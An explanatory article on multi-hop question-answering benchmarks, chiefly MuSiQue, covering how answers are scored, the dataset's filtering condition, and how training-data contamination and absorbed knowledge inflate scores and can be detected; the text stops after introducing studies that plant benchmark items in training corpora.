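# Benchmark saturation and contamination in multi-hop question answering: why datasets such as MuSiQue lose diagnostic value after release

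## Multi-hop question answering and how it is scored

Multi-hop question answering is a natural language processing task in which answering a question requires two or more linked facts, each needed to find the next. The facts are usually in different documents, so a system has to find the right documents and connect what they contain. Since 2018, researchers have published large collections of these questions, with answers, as benchmarks. A system answers hundreds or thousands of the questions, and its score is used to measure how well it searches and reasons. The three standard collections are HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which all take their facts from Wikipedia. Language models also train on Wikipedia and can now answer some of the questions in each collection without being given any documents.

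*MuSiQue* (Trivedi et al., 2021) breaks the question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" into two simpler ones. The answer to the first, "Who was the first President of Namibia?", is Sam Nujoma. The answer to the second, "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?", is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Each step is called a hop. Nujoma is the bridge entity, because the second hop requires his name and the full question does not give it.

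Some chains are longer. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" takes three hops: Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Chains can also branch. Another MuSiQue question asks when the first McDonald's opened in England, but it describes McDonald's only as the source of the word "McDonaldization" and England only as the country that contains Horndean. Identifying the restaurant and identifying the country are independent hops, and both must be completed before the final hop, finding the opening date.

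### The three datasets

The term "bridge entity" comes from Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*. Their dataset holds 112,779 questions written by crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and had to write a question that needed both. For about three quarters of the questions, the first article linked to the second, whose subject could then act as the bridge. The rest compare two things of the same kind, for instance by asking whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Most questions need two hops, but Yang and colleagues judged that 6 in a sample of 100 evaluation questions needed only one of the two paragraphs.

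Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, used a program instead of crowd workers to write the 192,606 questions in 2WikiMultihopQA. The program draws on Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. It joins two triples (Summit Entertainment distributed *La La Land*; Bernd Eichinger founded Summit Entertainment) and fills in a template to ask who founded the company that distributed the film. It keeps the question only if the film's Wikipedia summary mentions the company but not the founder, and the company's summary mentions the founder. Most questions require two paragraphs, but one type, which asks for example which of two films has the older director, requires four.

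MuSiQue is the smallest of the three, with 24,814 questions of two to four hops. It appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. Trivedi and colleagues took single-hop questions from five existing datasets, all based on English Wikipedia, and linked them into chains in which the answer to one question appears in the next. They removed chains that a test model could answer without following every step, then paid crowd workers to write each remaining chain as a single question.

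### Marking an answer

A benchmark needs a rule for deciding whether an answer is right, and three rules are in common use. Two of them compare words. The scoring script first normalises both the system's answer and the reference answer; the usual procedure, as Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, describe it, puts everything in lower case and removes articles, punctuation and surplus spaces. Exact match (EM) then gives 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. F1 gives credit for overlap. If *c* is the number of words the two answers share, precision is *c* divided by the length of the system's answer, recall is *c* divided by the length of the reference, and

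F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

The third rule uses a second language model, called a judge model, to check whether the answer means the same as the reference.

The same correct answer can score differently under different rules. Suppose a system answers the Namibia question with "President Hifikepunye Pohamba" and the reference answer is "Hifikepunye Pohamba". EM is 0 because of the extra word. F1 is 0.8, because two of the answer's three words match (precision 2/3) and both reference words are present (recall 1). A competent judge model marks the answer correct.

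F1 can also reward a wrong answer. Ho and colleagues ask for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The correct answer is John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter. A system that stops after the first hop and names the father, John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, matches five of the six words and scores 0.83, slightly more than the correct answer about Namibia. Shared family names and numbered titles make the problem worse here than in most questions, but partial credit for an unfinished chain is a risk in multi-hop work.

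EM understates what a model knows from memory more than what it reads from a supplied text. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that a model had produced from memory and EM had marked wrong. The questions were single-hop queries that people had typed into a search engine. Only 62% of the answers were actually wrong. Twenty differed from the reference only in phrasing ("April 15th" for "April 15"), twenty were correct answers that the annotators had not listed, and seventeen were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article behind them. A system that copies its answer from a supplied text has less trouble of this kind because it tends to copy the wording the annotators saw.

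Judge models avoid the wording problem, but they can err. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a judge's verdict alongside a cruder test, which checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the system's reply, and separately categorizes replies that pass this test but fail with the judge. Papers also use different scoring rules, so a MuSiQue score is hard to interpret unless the rule is given. *MemRetriever* (2026) lists EM, F1 and judge accuracy in separate columns because the earlier systems it covers had followed different protocols.

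### Four test settings

What the system gets to see matters even more than how its answer is marked. There are four usual arrangements.

In the first setting, the model sees only the question. Roberts and colleagues named this closed-book question answering, after exams that students must take from memory. Accuracy in this setting is the closed-book score.

In the second setting, the model gets the question and only the gold documents, the ones that contain the needed facts. It doesn't have to search for documents, so any remaining errors come from misreading, from combining the facts incorrectly, or from faulty reference answers.

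The third setting mixes the gold documents with distractors. For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues used each question as a search query to find eight similar Wikipedia paragraphs, then shuffled them with the two gold ones. 2WikiMultihopQA also supplies ten paragraphs per question. MuSiQue supplies twenty, of which two to four are gold. Its distractors are harder to rule out because they are gold paragraphs for other single-hop questions.

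In the fourth setting, the system must find the relevant paragraphs itself by searching a corpus. In the "full wiki" version of HotpotQA, the corpus is the first paragraph of every Wikipedia article, more than five million paragraphs in total.

Yang and colleagues tested one baseline model in the last three settings, and its F1 fell from 63.6 with gold paragraphs to 58.3 with distractors and 34.4 with the full wiki. The last drop comes mostly from the search. Between the distractor and full-wiki settings, F1 fell only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions, which usually name both of the things to look up, but from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions. An article about someone the question does not name is hard to find by searching with only the question's words.

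That baseline could only copy a span of text from the paragraphs it received, or answer yes or no, so without the paragraphs it had almost no way to answer. In 2018, the gap between settings therefore fairly measured how much of the difficulty lay in search and how much in reading. The gap is no longer a reliable measure for models that write answers from memory, which they can do in every setting. The MuSiQue prompt in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) includes 18 documents, instructs the model to answer "solely from the provided documents", and allows it to declare the question unanswerable. A correct answer does not show whether the model followed that instruction.

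### From reading task to retrieval benchmark

MuSiQue was originally a reading test that gave a system twenty paragraphs per question and required no search. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022), by the same four researchers, changed this by using MuSiQue and other datasets to test a search method. HotpotQA came with a Wikipedia corpus to search, but MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA did not. For each of those two datasets, the researchers therefore pooled the paragraphs from all the questions, both gold and distractor, and had their system search the pool.

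*HippoRAG* (2024) used the same method on a smaller scale to save money. It took 1,000 questions from the MuSiQue validation set and pooled only their paragraphs, which left 11,656 passages after removing duplicates. Its successor, HippoRAG-2, kept this corpus. Sanchez and Dehnad (2026) report in *The Commercial Tax* that it is now the standard protocol for comparing retrieval systems on MuSiQue, and Wei and colleagues still used it in October 2026.

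Many of these comparisons don't score the answer and instead report Recall@*k*, the percentage of the needed passages that appear among the top *k* search results. Sanchez and Dehnad illustrate it with a question about the famous bridge in the birth city of the composer of *Scanderbeg*. The composer is Vivaldi, the city is Venice, and the bridge is the Rialto, and each fact is in a different passage. A retriever that returns two of the three passages among its first five results scores 67% on Recall@5, and a model given only those two passages lacks one of the three facts.

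The pool is small, and it is certain to contain every passage needed. Sanchez and Dehnad count an average of about 80 words per passage, which puts the whole corpus at about 930,000 words. HotpotQA's full wiki has more than 400 times as many paragraphs. Papers also use different pools. *ConRAG* (2026) draws on all the validation questions and gets about 26,300 documents, while the original pool, from Khot and colleagues, also includes the training and test questions. "Accuracy on MuSiQue" can therefore refer to reading twenty paragraphs or to searching any of three corpora, and the scores are not interchangeable.

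### Memory and retrieval in one system

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, or parameters, without being shown a text. Roberts and colleagues worked with T5, a language model that had learned by filling in missing words in ordinary web text, such as a sentence about Franklin Roosevelt's birth. After some further training on questions and answers, the model could give his date of birth when asked, with no text to consult. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the smallest version (220 million parameters) scored 23.8 and the largest (11 billion) scored 42.3. *NanoKnow* (2026) also found that larger models did better without a text in a family of small open models, and that they gained relatively less from being given a passage containing the answer.

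Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a search step. A retriever fetches documents for the question, and a language model, the reader, writes an answer using them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name and built the first such system over 21 million chunks of Wikipedia. They described it as combining two memories, a parametric one in the reader and a non-parametric one in the document index, which people can inspect and update. The reader could still answer from its parametric memory when retrieval failed. On Natural Questions, the same search-engine questions that Roberts and colleagues had checked by hand, the system was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage, and it does help users, but a score that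 includes these answers overstates how good the retriever is.

Multi-hop questions make the two memories more interdependent, because the system often has to search more than once. In the method of Khot and colleagues, the model writes one sentence of reasoning, uses it as the next search query, and draws on the new paragraphs to write the next sentence. To answer which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in, the system must first work out that the maker is Mack Rides and then search for Mack Rides. Ideally the name comes from a retrieved paragraph, but the model can also supply it from memory, in which case parametric knowledge improves the retrieval score as well as the answer.

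Khot and colleagues also ran their readers without retrieval to test how well they could answer from memory. On HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, GPT-3, then among the strongest models, did much worse from memory than with their search method. On a fourth dataset, IIRC, the method's recall of the needed paragraphs was 21 points higher than that of a single search, but GPT-3's answers were no better. GPT-3 scored about the same on IIRC without any documents, and Khot and colleagues suspected that it already knew the facts.

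In 2022, answering correctly from the question alone was an oddity of one dataset. Models have grown since, and the knowledge stored in their parameters has grown with them. People still read MuSiQue scores as a measure of retrieval and multi-step reasoning over text, but it is unclear what such a score means when a model can answer many of the questions correctly without the text.

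## What MuSiQue guarantees, and for which models

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue because systems were answering multi-hop questions correctly without following the hops. They illustrate the problem with a HotpotQA question that asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* was best known for. A careful reader identifies the author as Kurt Vonnegut, then looks for his famous satire, *Slaughterhouse-Five*. But the paragraphs supplied with the question describe only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can pick out the title without learning who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. If the paragraphs had covered several satirists, the model would have needed Vonnegut's name to choose the right novel.

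Answering a hop without using the answer to the previous hop is called disconnected reasoning. Trivedi et al. (2020) introduced the term and a way to measure it in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*. They gave a model each question twice, leaving out a different gold paragraph each time, and kept the answer the model was more confident in. If that answer was right, the model had not needed to combine the paragraphs. XLNet, a strong language model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 of those points. That remainder was about the same for the much simpler 2018 baseline, so most of the progress on HotpotQA between the two models came from better disconnected reasoning.

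Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, had already trained a version of BERT, an earlier language model, that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine information across paragraphs. It scored 67.1 F1 on HotpotQA with distractors, when the best system on the leaderboard scored 69.8. Graduate students could also manage with one hop, scoring 82.1 on bridge questions with one gold paragraph missing, against 87.4 for students who saw all ten paragraphs.

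When Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, they found only 27 that needed more than one hop. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the Vonnegut case. Another 26 contained unnecessary description. In a question about who founded Kaiser Ventures, for example, the detail that he was known as the father of modern American shipbuilding is unnecessary because the company had only one founder. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, writes that one hop is enough for nearly 61% of HotpotQA's multi-hop questions. That is the sum of 35 and 26, so the figure seems to describe this small sample of bridge questions and not the whole dataset. On most comparison questions, the one-paragraph model did little better than chance.

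Min and colleagues also tried to repair the dataset. They chose the distractors that most misled their model from a wider pool of paragraphs, and its score dropped to 46.8. After they retrained the model on distractors of the same kind, its score recovered to 60.1, so the repair lost much of its effect.

### A condition stated for a model

Trivedi and colleagues use a small calculation to explain what a better dataset needs. Suppose a model gets any single hop right with probability *p*, independently of the other hops. If it follows every step of a *k*-hop question, it succeeds with probability at most *p*^*k*. It can also skip to the last hop and try to answer it without the preceding answer, which works with probability *r*. Adding hops lowers *p*^*k* but leaves *r* unchanged. With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, following the steps is more likely to succeed for two hops (0.64 against 0.5), but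 the shortcut is more likely to succeed for four (0.5 against 0.41). A dataset meant to reward multi-hop reasoning therefore has to keep *r* well below *p*^*k*.

To turn this into a test, they represent a question as a graph. Each hop *qᵢ* is a node with the answer *aᵢ*, and an edge (*qⱼ*, *qᵢ*) means that hop *qᵢ* uses the answer to hop *qⱼ*. *C* is the set of paragraphs that come with the question, and *M* is a trained question-answering model. The question satisfies the MuSiQue condition if

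*M*(*qᵢ* with *aⱼ* masked; *C*) ≠ *aᵢ* for every edge (*qⱼ*, *qᵢ*), and

*M*(*qᵢ*; ∅) ≠ *aᵢ* for every hop *qᵢ*.

The first line requires the second hop to depend on the first. For the Namibia question, *M* gets all the paragraphs and the second hop with the bridge entity blanked out, "Who succeeded ___?", and must fail to produce Hifikepunye Pohamba. The second line requires each hop to depend on the text. *M* gets each hop in full ("Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?") with an empty set of paragraphs, written ∅, and must fail on both.

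The connection requirement alone does not ensure that a model uses the text. A model can meet it by recalling Nujoma from memory and then recalling who followed him. The calculation above counts this as answering both hops properly, because *p* includes hops answered from memory as well as from the text. Only the text requirement excludes such a model. Trivedi and colleagues added it because earlier reading datasets had turned out to contain many questions that models could answer without the passage.

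### How the pipeline applies the condition

MuSiQue is built from single-hop questions in SQuAD, Natural Questions, MLQA, T-REx and Zero-Shot RE, each with its answer and a paragraph containing that answer. Because errors in single-hop questions multiply when the questions are chained, Trivedi and colleagues first discarded any question that none of their trained models could answer even partly when given the paragraph. They then looked for pairs of questions with different paragraphs in which the answer to one question was a named entity that appeared in the other.

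The next step, disconnection filtering, applied the condition to these pairs. For the first question of a pair, Trivedi and colleagues trained models to answer without a paragraph, and kept the question only if the models' mean F1 was below 0.5. For the second question, they masked the bridge entity, mixed the gold paragraph with distractors, and had Longformer, a 2020 language model designed for long texts, try to answer. The cut-off for the second question depended on both Longformer's answers and whether it had identified the right paragraph. Trivedi and colleagues chose the cut-offs after looking at predictions by hand. They describe the choice as a trade-off, because a stricter filter leaves a smaller dataset.

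MuSiQue does not apply the text requirement to the second question of a pair. Under that requirement, a model given the complete question but no text must fail to answer it. The paper gives simplicity as one reason for the exemption and adds that the masking test already removes some of the questions at risk. In a longer chain, only the last question is exempt. If the pairs A–B and B–C both survive, for example, they can form the three-hop chain A–B–C, in which B has passed the masking test as the second question of A–B and the text requirement as the first question of B–C.

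The split into training, validation and test questions was just as deliberate. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) had found that about 30% of the test questions in three popular single-hop datasets had a near-duplicate in the training set. Trivedi and colleagues therefore counted two multi-hop questions as overlapping if they shared a hop, the answer to any hop or a supporting paragraph, and they allowed no overlap between the training questions and the validation or test questions. The separation is nearly complete, though *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports leaving out 22 of the 19,938 training questions because they matched a validation question or one of its hops.

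Trivedi and colleagues found the distractors by searching with the wording of the hops, after deleting the intermediate answers. The distractors therefore match the question about as well as the gold paragraphs do for a reader who has not identified the bridge entity.

### Unanswerable twins

Trivedi and colleagues also released a larger version, MuSiQue-Full, in which every question appears twice. For the second copy, they picked one hop and rebuilt the set of paragraphs so that none contained the answer to that hop. A system gets credit for its answer to the first copy only if it correctly judges that the first copy is answerable and the second is not. In the validation scores published with the data, their best system under this paired rule had an F1 of 34.4, compared with 48.6 on the answerable copies alone.

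The twins offer some protection against memorized answers, and this protection does not depend on *M*. A model that has memorized who succeeded Nujoma is likely to answer both copies, and if it does, it scores zero on the pair. To score, it has to check whether the paragraphs support the memorized answer. Roig credits the unanswerable questions with MuSiQue's resistance to shortcuts, but most published comparisons do not include them. Khot and colleagues used only the answerable questions when they turned MuSiQue into a search benchmark, and later retrieval work has mostly done the same. For those scores, the protection comes from the filter, the split and the distractors.

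### The 2021 results

Trivedi and colleagues compared the answerable version of MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, using about 20,000 training questions from each of the older datasets to keep the comparison fair. One model saw only the question. Another had to choose a single paragraph and answer from it. The rest had access to all the paragraphs.

| F1 in 2021 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
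|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| One paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Best system with all paragraphs | about 75 | about 80 | about 50 |

By the standards of the time, MuSiQue was a clear success. Its questions gave the question-only model almost no clues to the answers, and the one-paragraph model scored about half as high on MuSiQue as on the other datasets. The best system split each question into its hops and answered them in order, scoring 49.7 on the validation questions. A model that read all twenty paragraphs in one pass scored 42.3. Both scored well below humans.

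Part of the question-only gap in the table is due to question type. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA include comparisons, and a model choosing between two films named in the question will be right about half the time by guessing. MuSiQue has no questions of this kind, since every answer is the answer to a final hop. The one-paragraph score of 32 is nearly two thirds of the best system's score with all the paragraphs, so even in 2021 a good part of the attainable score on MuSiQue did not require combining two paragraphs. Some of the 32 will be partial credit for overlapping words.

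To find out which steps of the pipeline mattered, Trivedi and colleagues rebuilt the dataset without them. They had no crowd workers to phrase the new chains, so they trained a language model to write the questions. Without disconnection filtering, scores rose sharply, both for models that read all the paragraphs and for those limited to shortcuts. Replacing the split designed to limit overlap with the training data with a random one weakened the dataset even more. The one-paragraph model then scored in the 80s, almost level with a model that read all the paragraphs, because many of the hops and answers had appeared in its training data. Drawing the distractors from all of Wikipedia also made the questions easier.

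The size of the split's effect is a reason for caution about the 4.6 figure. A careful split stops a model from reusing answers it learned from MuSiQue's training questions, but it doesn't affect what the model learned before training on MuSiQue.

### Which models the guarantee covers

Whether a question meets the MuSiQue condition depends on the model as well as the question. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" can meet it for a model that has learned nothing about Namibian politics, but not for a model that has learned who the first president was, even when both are given the same paragraphs. For MuSiQue, *M* was a set of models available around 2020, each with a few hundred million parameters, so the guarantee covers only models that have learned no more than those had.

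As models learn more, the text requirement weakens faster than the connection requirement. Connection depends largely on wording. However much a model knows, it cannot tell who succeeded "___" unless the paragraphs reveal the answer, and extra knowledge helps only if the masked question still contains a revealing description. The text requirement depends directly on what a model has learned from other sources, so each fact a newer model learns can let it pass a hop that *M* failed.

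Even in 2021, *M* was not the best model at recalling facts. Lewis and colleagues compared two closed-book models on Natural Questions, one of MuSiQue's five sources, using questions whose answers did not occur in the training set. BART-large, with about 400 million parameters, got 0.8% of them right. T5-11B, the largest model that Roberts and colleagues had tested, got 9.4%, which is still low but more than ten times as high. T5-11B was already public when Trivedi and colleagues were building their filter.

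The question-only score of 4.6 also came from a BART-large model, which was a poor choice for detecting knowledge of the underlying facts. BART-large scored 26.5% on Natural Questions, mostly from test questions that repeated a training question or at least its answer. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reports the same pattern on WebQuestions, which is also single-hop. Of BART's correct answers, 604 appeared among the training answers and only five did not, and those five recombined words from the training answers and the question. On SQuAD, which is a source for MuSiQue as Natural Questions is, overlap is low and BART's accuracy was 1.5%. A model like this will do badly on any dataset split carefully to limit overlap. Its 4.6 on MuSiQue is therefore good evidence that the questions contain few giveaways, but weak evidence that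 a model that had learned more of Wikipedia would not have known the underlying facts.

The guarantee was approximate even for *M*. The filter required a mean F1 below 0.5, so a first hop that the test models answered perfectly four times in ten and missed completely the other six would stay in the dataset. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran the filter again on questions that had already passed, using models of the same general kind. It kept 87.7% of the first questions and 79.0% of the second ones. Some of the loss is ordinary variation between training runs, so a question's place in MuSiQue depended partly on luck.

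The untested last hop matters more now than it did in 2021. A model can read in one paragraph that Sam Nujoma was Namibia's first president, recall who succeeded him, and answer correctly without the second gold paragraph. This is a minor flaw in a reading test, where the model is given all twenty paragraphs, but in a retrieval benchmark it hides the failure to retrieve that second paragraph.

Trivedi and colleagues tested whether MuSiQue's difficulty depended on the models they had used to filter it. They ran a recurrent neural network, an older design that had played no part in the filtering, and it also scored far lower on MuSiQue than on the other two datasets. This makes it unlikely that they had merely collected questions that Longformer happens to get wrong. But a recurrent network like this starts with little more than a table of word meanings and has much less world knowledge than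 Longformer, so the test doesn't show whether MuSiQue is also hard for models with more knowledge.

Trivedi and colleagues state MuSiQue's condition for connected reasoning in terms of "a strong trained model". They do not predict that the questions will stay unanswerable without the text for later, larger models. They conclude that, compared with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue is harder overall and harder to solve by disconnected reasoning. They also say that it requires connected reasoning by design, which can sound like a permanent property of the questions if read without the definition. In their 2020 paper, they had defined how far shortcuts can solve a dataset in terms of the "strongest available" model architecture. By that definition, someone has to repeat the measurement whenever a stronger model appears, as the designers of later closed-book filters have done.

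The 2020 paper also concedes in its conclusion that the test for disconnected reasoning will "unfairly penalize" a model that connects what it reads with facts it already knows. Remembered facts were a small complication at that time, and the worry was that a good model might get too little credit. In a retrieval benchmark, the worry is that remembered facts give the system too much credit.

In the data release, Trivedi and colleagues explicitly warn that the single-hop questions behind MuSiQue's validation and test sets may occur in the training sets of SQuAD, Natural Questions and the other source datasets. They published a list of the affected questions and asked anyone who trains on those datasets to leave these questions out. A research group that fine-tunes one model on SQuAD can follow this advice, but it is much harder to follow for a model trained on a large part of the web, which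 contains many copies of the same questions and even more copies of the Wikipedia paragraphs behind them.

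## Contamination, absorbed knowledge and training on the dataset

Training can raise a language model's MuSiQue score in three ways. The model may have seen the benchmark's own questions with their answers (item contamination). It may have learned the facts behind the questions from ordinary text such as Wikipedia (absorbed source knowledge). Or its developers may have deliberately trained it on the dataset's public training questions before testing it on the validation questions. "Leakage" often covers more than one of these. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "knowledge leakage" for any question that a model can answer without retrieval, however it learned the answer.

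### What the model learns by each route

In item contamination, the model learns that a particular answer goes with a particular question. If it has memorized "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" together with "Hifikepunye Pohamba", it can answer without reading a document or identifying Sam Nujoma as the first president. It can even reproduce a wrong reference answer that careful reading would not produce. Even accidental contamination spoils a test, because the score no longer predicts how the model will do on unseen questions.

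Absorbed source knowledge is more general. A model that has learned who led Namibia can use the fact in any question about it, including questions nobody has written yet. Learning facts this way is legitimate, since it is one of the purposes of training on large amounts of text. It is a problem only for people who use MuSiQue scores to measure retrieval.

The dataset's training questions teach a model how long the chains are, how to split a question into hops, and what sort of phrase counts as an answer. All three datasets include training questions for this purpose. Using them becomes misleading when a paper compares a system trained this way with one that had no such training and credits the whole difference to the method.

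| Route | Closed-book score | Gold-document score | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item contamination | Rises | Rises where the model would have misread the documents | Rises only if the model has also seen the bridge entities and writes its own queries |
| Absorbed source knowledge | Rises | Rises a little, since the documents already supply the facts | Rises if the model writes its own queries |
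| Training on the training questions | Rises little on MuSiQue | Rises | Rises if the retriever or query writer had the training |

Item contamination can affect retrieval because MuSiQue includes each question's breakdown into hops, with the intermediate answers. A model trained on these files may have already seen an intermediate answer such as "Sam Nujoma". Training on MuSiQue's training questions produces a small closed-book gain because of the dataset's careful split.

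### Training on the public training questions

A fairly small number of training questions can be enough for a system to do well on MuSiQue. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small retriever on 1,800 MuSiQue training questions and tested it on 1,000 validation questions. The retriever works step by step, adding each passage it finds to its next query. The usual training shows it only correct passages, so it does not learn to recover from mistakes. On four-hop questions, 70% of its third-step queries already contained a wrong passage. The researchers instead trained it partly on its own queries, including those with mistakes, and it then outperformed every other system they tested on MuSiQue.

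One of those systems, HippoRAG 2, ran with an encoder that had no MuSiQue training, so some of the new method's lead may come from training on MuSiQue's style of question. The comparison between the two ways of training the retriever is fairer, because both versions were trained on MuSiQue. The new method also kept its advantage on longer questions built from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, on which neither version had trained.

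*SEARCH-R* (Fu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on MuSiQue alone to split questions into hops, then tested the whole system on all three datasets. The paper presents the results as evidence of good generalization, but the system's lead over its best competitor was largest on MuSiQue with each of the three readers.

| Lead in F1 points | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
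| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Familiarity with MuSiQue would produce this pattern, but so would MuSiQue's longer chains, because splitting a question well helps more when the chain is longer. Training also does not fully explain the pattern. When Fu and colleagues removed the trained component, F1 on MuSiQue fell by 8.4 points with Llama, which is more than the lead, but by 2.5 points with GPT-4o-mini, which is about half the lead.

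Search agents, which are language models trained to issue their own queries, can learn from the same material. A dataset for such agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, pairs questions labelled as MuSiQue with their answers and the code for a Wikipedia search tool. One question is about the birth year of the philosopher who argued that people are born as blank slates, and its listed answer is 1632.

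Models can learn shortcuts as well as skills from training questions. Trivedi and colleagues trained a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question. It scored only 3.4 F1 on MuSiQue, but 18.4 on HotpotQA and 50.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so it must have learned what kind of phrase in a set of paragraphs tends to be the answer. A similar model scored 69.5 on a version of MuSiQue with a random split. With such a split, a system can learn much of what it needs for the validation questions without learning to answer questions.

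### Hard cases

Some kinds of exposure are hard to classify as contamination, absorbed knowledge or training on the dataset. The easiest case to classify is a model trained on the Wikipedia article that a question draws on, but not on the question itself. This is absorbed source knowledge, and it is normal for large language models.

A model trained on SQuAD or Natural Questions is harder to classify. It may have seen one of MuSiQue's hops word for word, with its answer, but not the MuSiQue question itself, so under a strict definition there is no item contamination. However, the answer to the last hop is also the answer to the whole question, and Trivedi and colleagues counted a shared hop as overlap when they split the dataset. By their standard, the question is partly contaminated. A correct answer no longer shows that the model can find or read the passage for the hop it has seen, though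 the model still has to work out which hops the question contains.

Training on reworded validation questions is item contamination, since the model learns the same pairing of question and answer. But a short question can match a validation question by coincidence. "Who was Namibia's second president?" is effectively a paraphrase of the MuSiQue question, yet a quiz writer who had never heard of MuSiQue could easily write it. A coincidental match is much less likely for longer questions, such as the one that leads from Louis XVI style to Marie Antoinette, then to her mother, then to Vienna, where her mother died, and asks when Napoleon occupied the city.

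Finally, a model may have seen a question without its answer, for instance in a copy of MuSiQue's test file. Learning the question's wording is of little use by itself. If the copy includes the paragraphs, the model may also have learned some of the facts, as it could have from Wikipedia. This becomes contamination if someone has a stronger model answer the questions and then trains the original model on those answers.

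### How to look for contamination

Developers most often test for contamination by looking for *n*-grams, or runs of *n* words, that a benchmark shares with the training corpus. They cut each benchmark item into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, search the corpus for each run, and label the item contaminated if enough of them turn up. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe two versions in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*. PaLM's developers set the threshold at 70% of an item's eight-word runs. Llama 2's developers counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that fell within matching runs of more than ten tokens, and sorted the items into four grades from clean to dirty. Developers then compare the model's scores on clean and contaminated items, and if the scores are similar, they conclude that contamination did little harm. Jiang and colleagues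 object that unrelated texts often share runs of words, and that the test misses simple paraphrases.

Checking for eight-word overlaps with the training corpus is close to useless for MuSiQue if the item includes its paragraphs. Twenty paragraphs averaging about 80 words contain about 1,460 eight-word runs, while a 15-word question adds only eight. If a model has trained on the same Wikipedia text but never on MuSiQue, more than 99% of the runs will match. The item will look contaminated even though the corpus contains neither the question nor a statement pairing it with its answer. Overlap audits of large training corpora have flagged nearly all of SQuAD's validation items, which include a Wikipedia passage, but only a few percent of Natural Questions items, where the question stands alone.

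Searching for passages also skews the comparison of scores. The "clean" items are those whose passages are missing from the corpus, so the model has had less chance to learn the facts. If it does worse on them, the developer may blame contamination when the cause is a lack of knowledge. A better search would leave out the passages and look for the question's wording close to its answer.

Other methods need access to the model but not to the corpus. Many use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model. If the model gives the *i*-th of *n* tokens the probability *pᵢ*, based on the tokens before it, then

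perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*).

Memorized text has a low perplexity. A membership test compares the perplexity of a benchmark item with that of similar texts the model cannot have seen. If the item's perplexity is lower by a large enough margin, the test classifies the item as part of the training data.

Knowledge of the facts can also distort the result of this test. A model that has learned Namibian history will give "Hifikepunye Pohamba" a high probability after the question whether or not it has seen the question before. The wording of the question is better evidence. If the model gives MuSiQue's exact phrasing a much higher probability than equally natural rewordings, it has probably seen the question. The order of the questions is stronger evidence still, because a model trained on the file may give the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled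 one, and knowledge of the world would not have that effect. Both checks require token probabilities, which the developers of closed models often do not provide.

A third approach compares a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. MuSiQue's questions all appeared together in 2021, so this comparison needs new ones. The new questions would have to concern old facts, because a fall in accuracy on questions about recent events may only mean that the model doesn't know about those events. Testers could write them by linking MuSiQue's own hops into new chains. A model that had memorized the original questions would do worse on the new chains, while one that knew the facts would do about as well as before.

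MuSiQue also allows a simpler check, because the validation answers are public and the test answers are not. A model that has memorized the validation answers should do better on the validation set than on the test set. As a baseline, the 2021 systems of Trivedi and colleagues ranged from scoring 1.6 F1 points higher on the validation set to scoring 5 points higher on the test set, so a ten-point lead on the validation set would be suspicious.

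### Planting benchmark items on purpose

A benchmark item can be in the training data without affecting a model's score. Researchers measure the effect by planting benchmark items in a corpus and training models on it.

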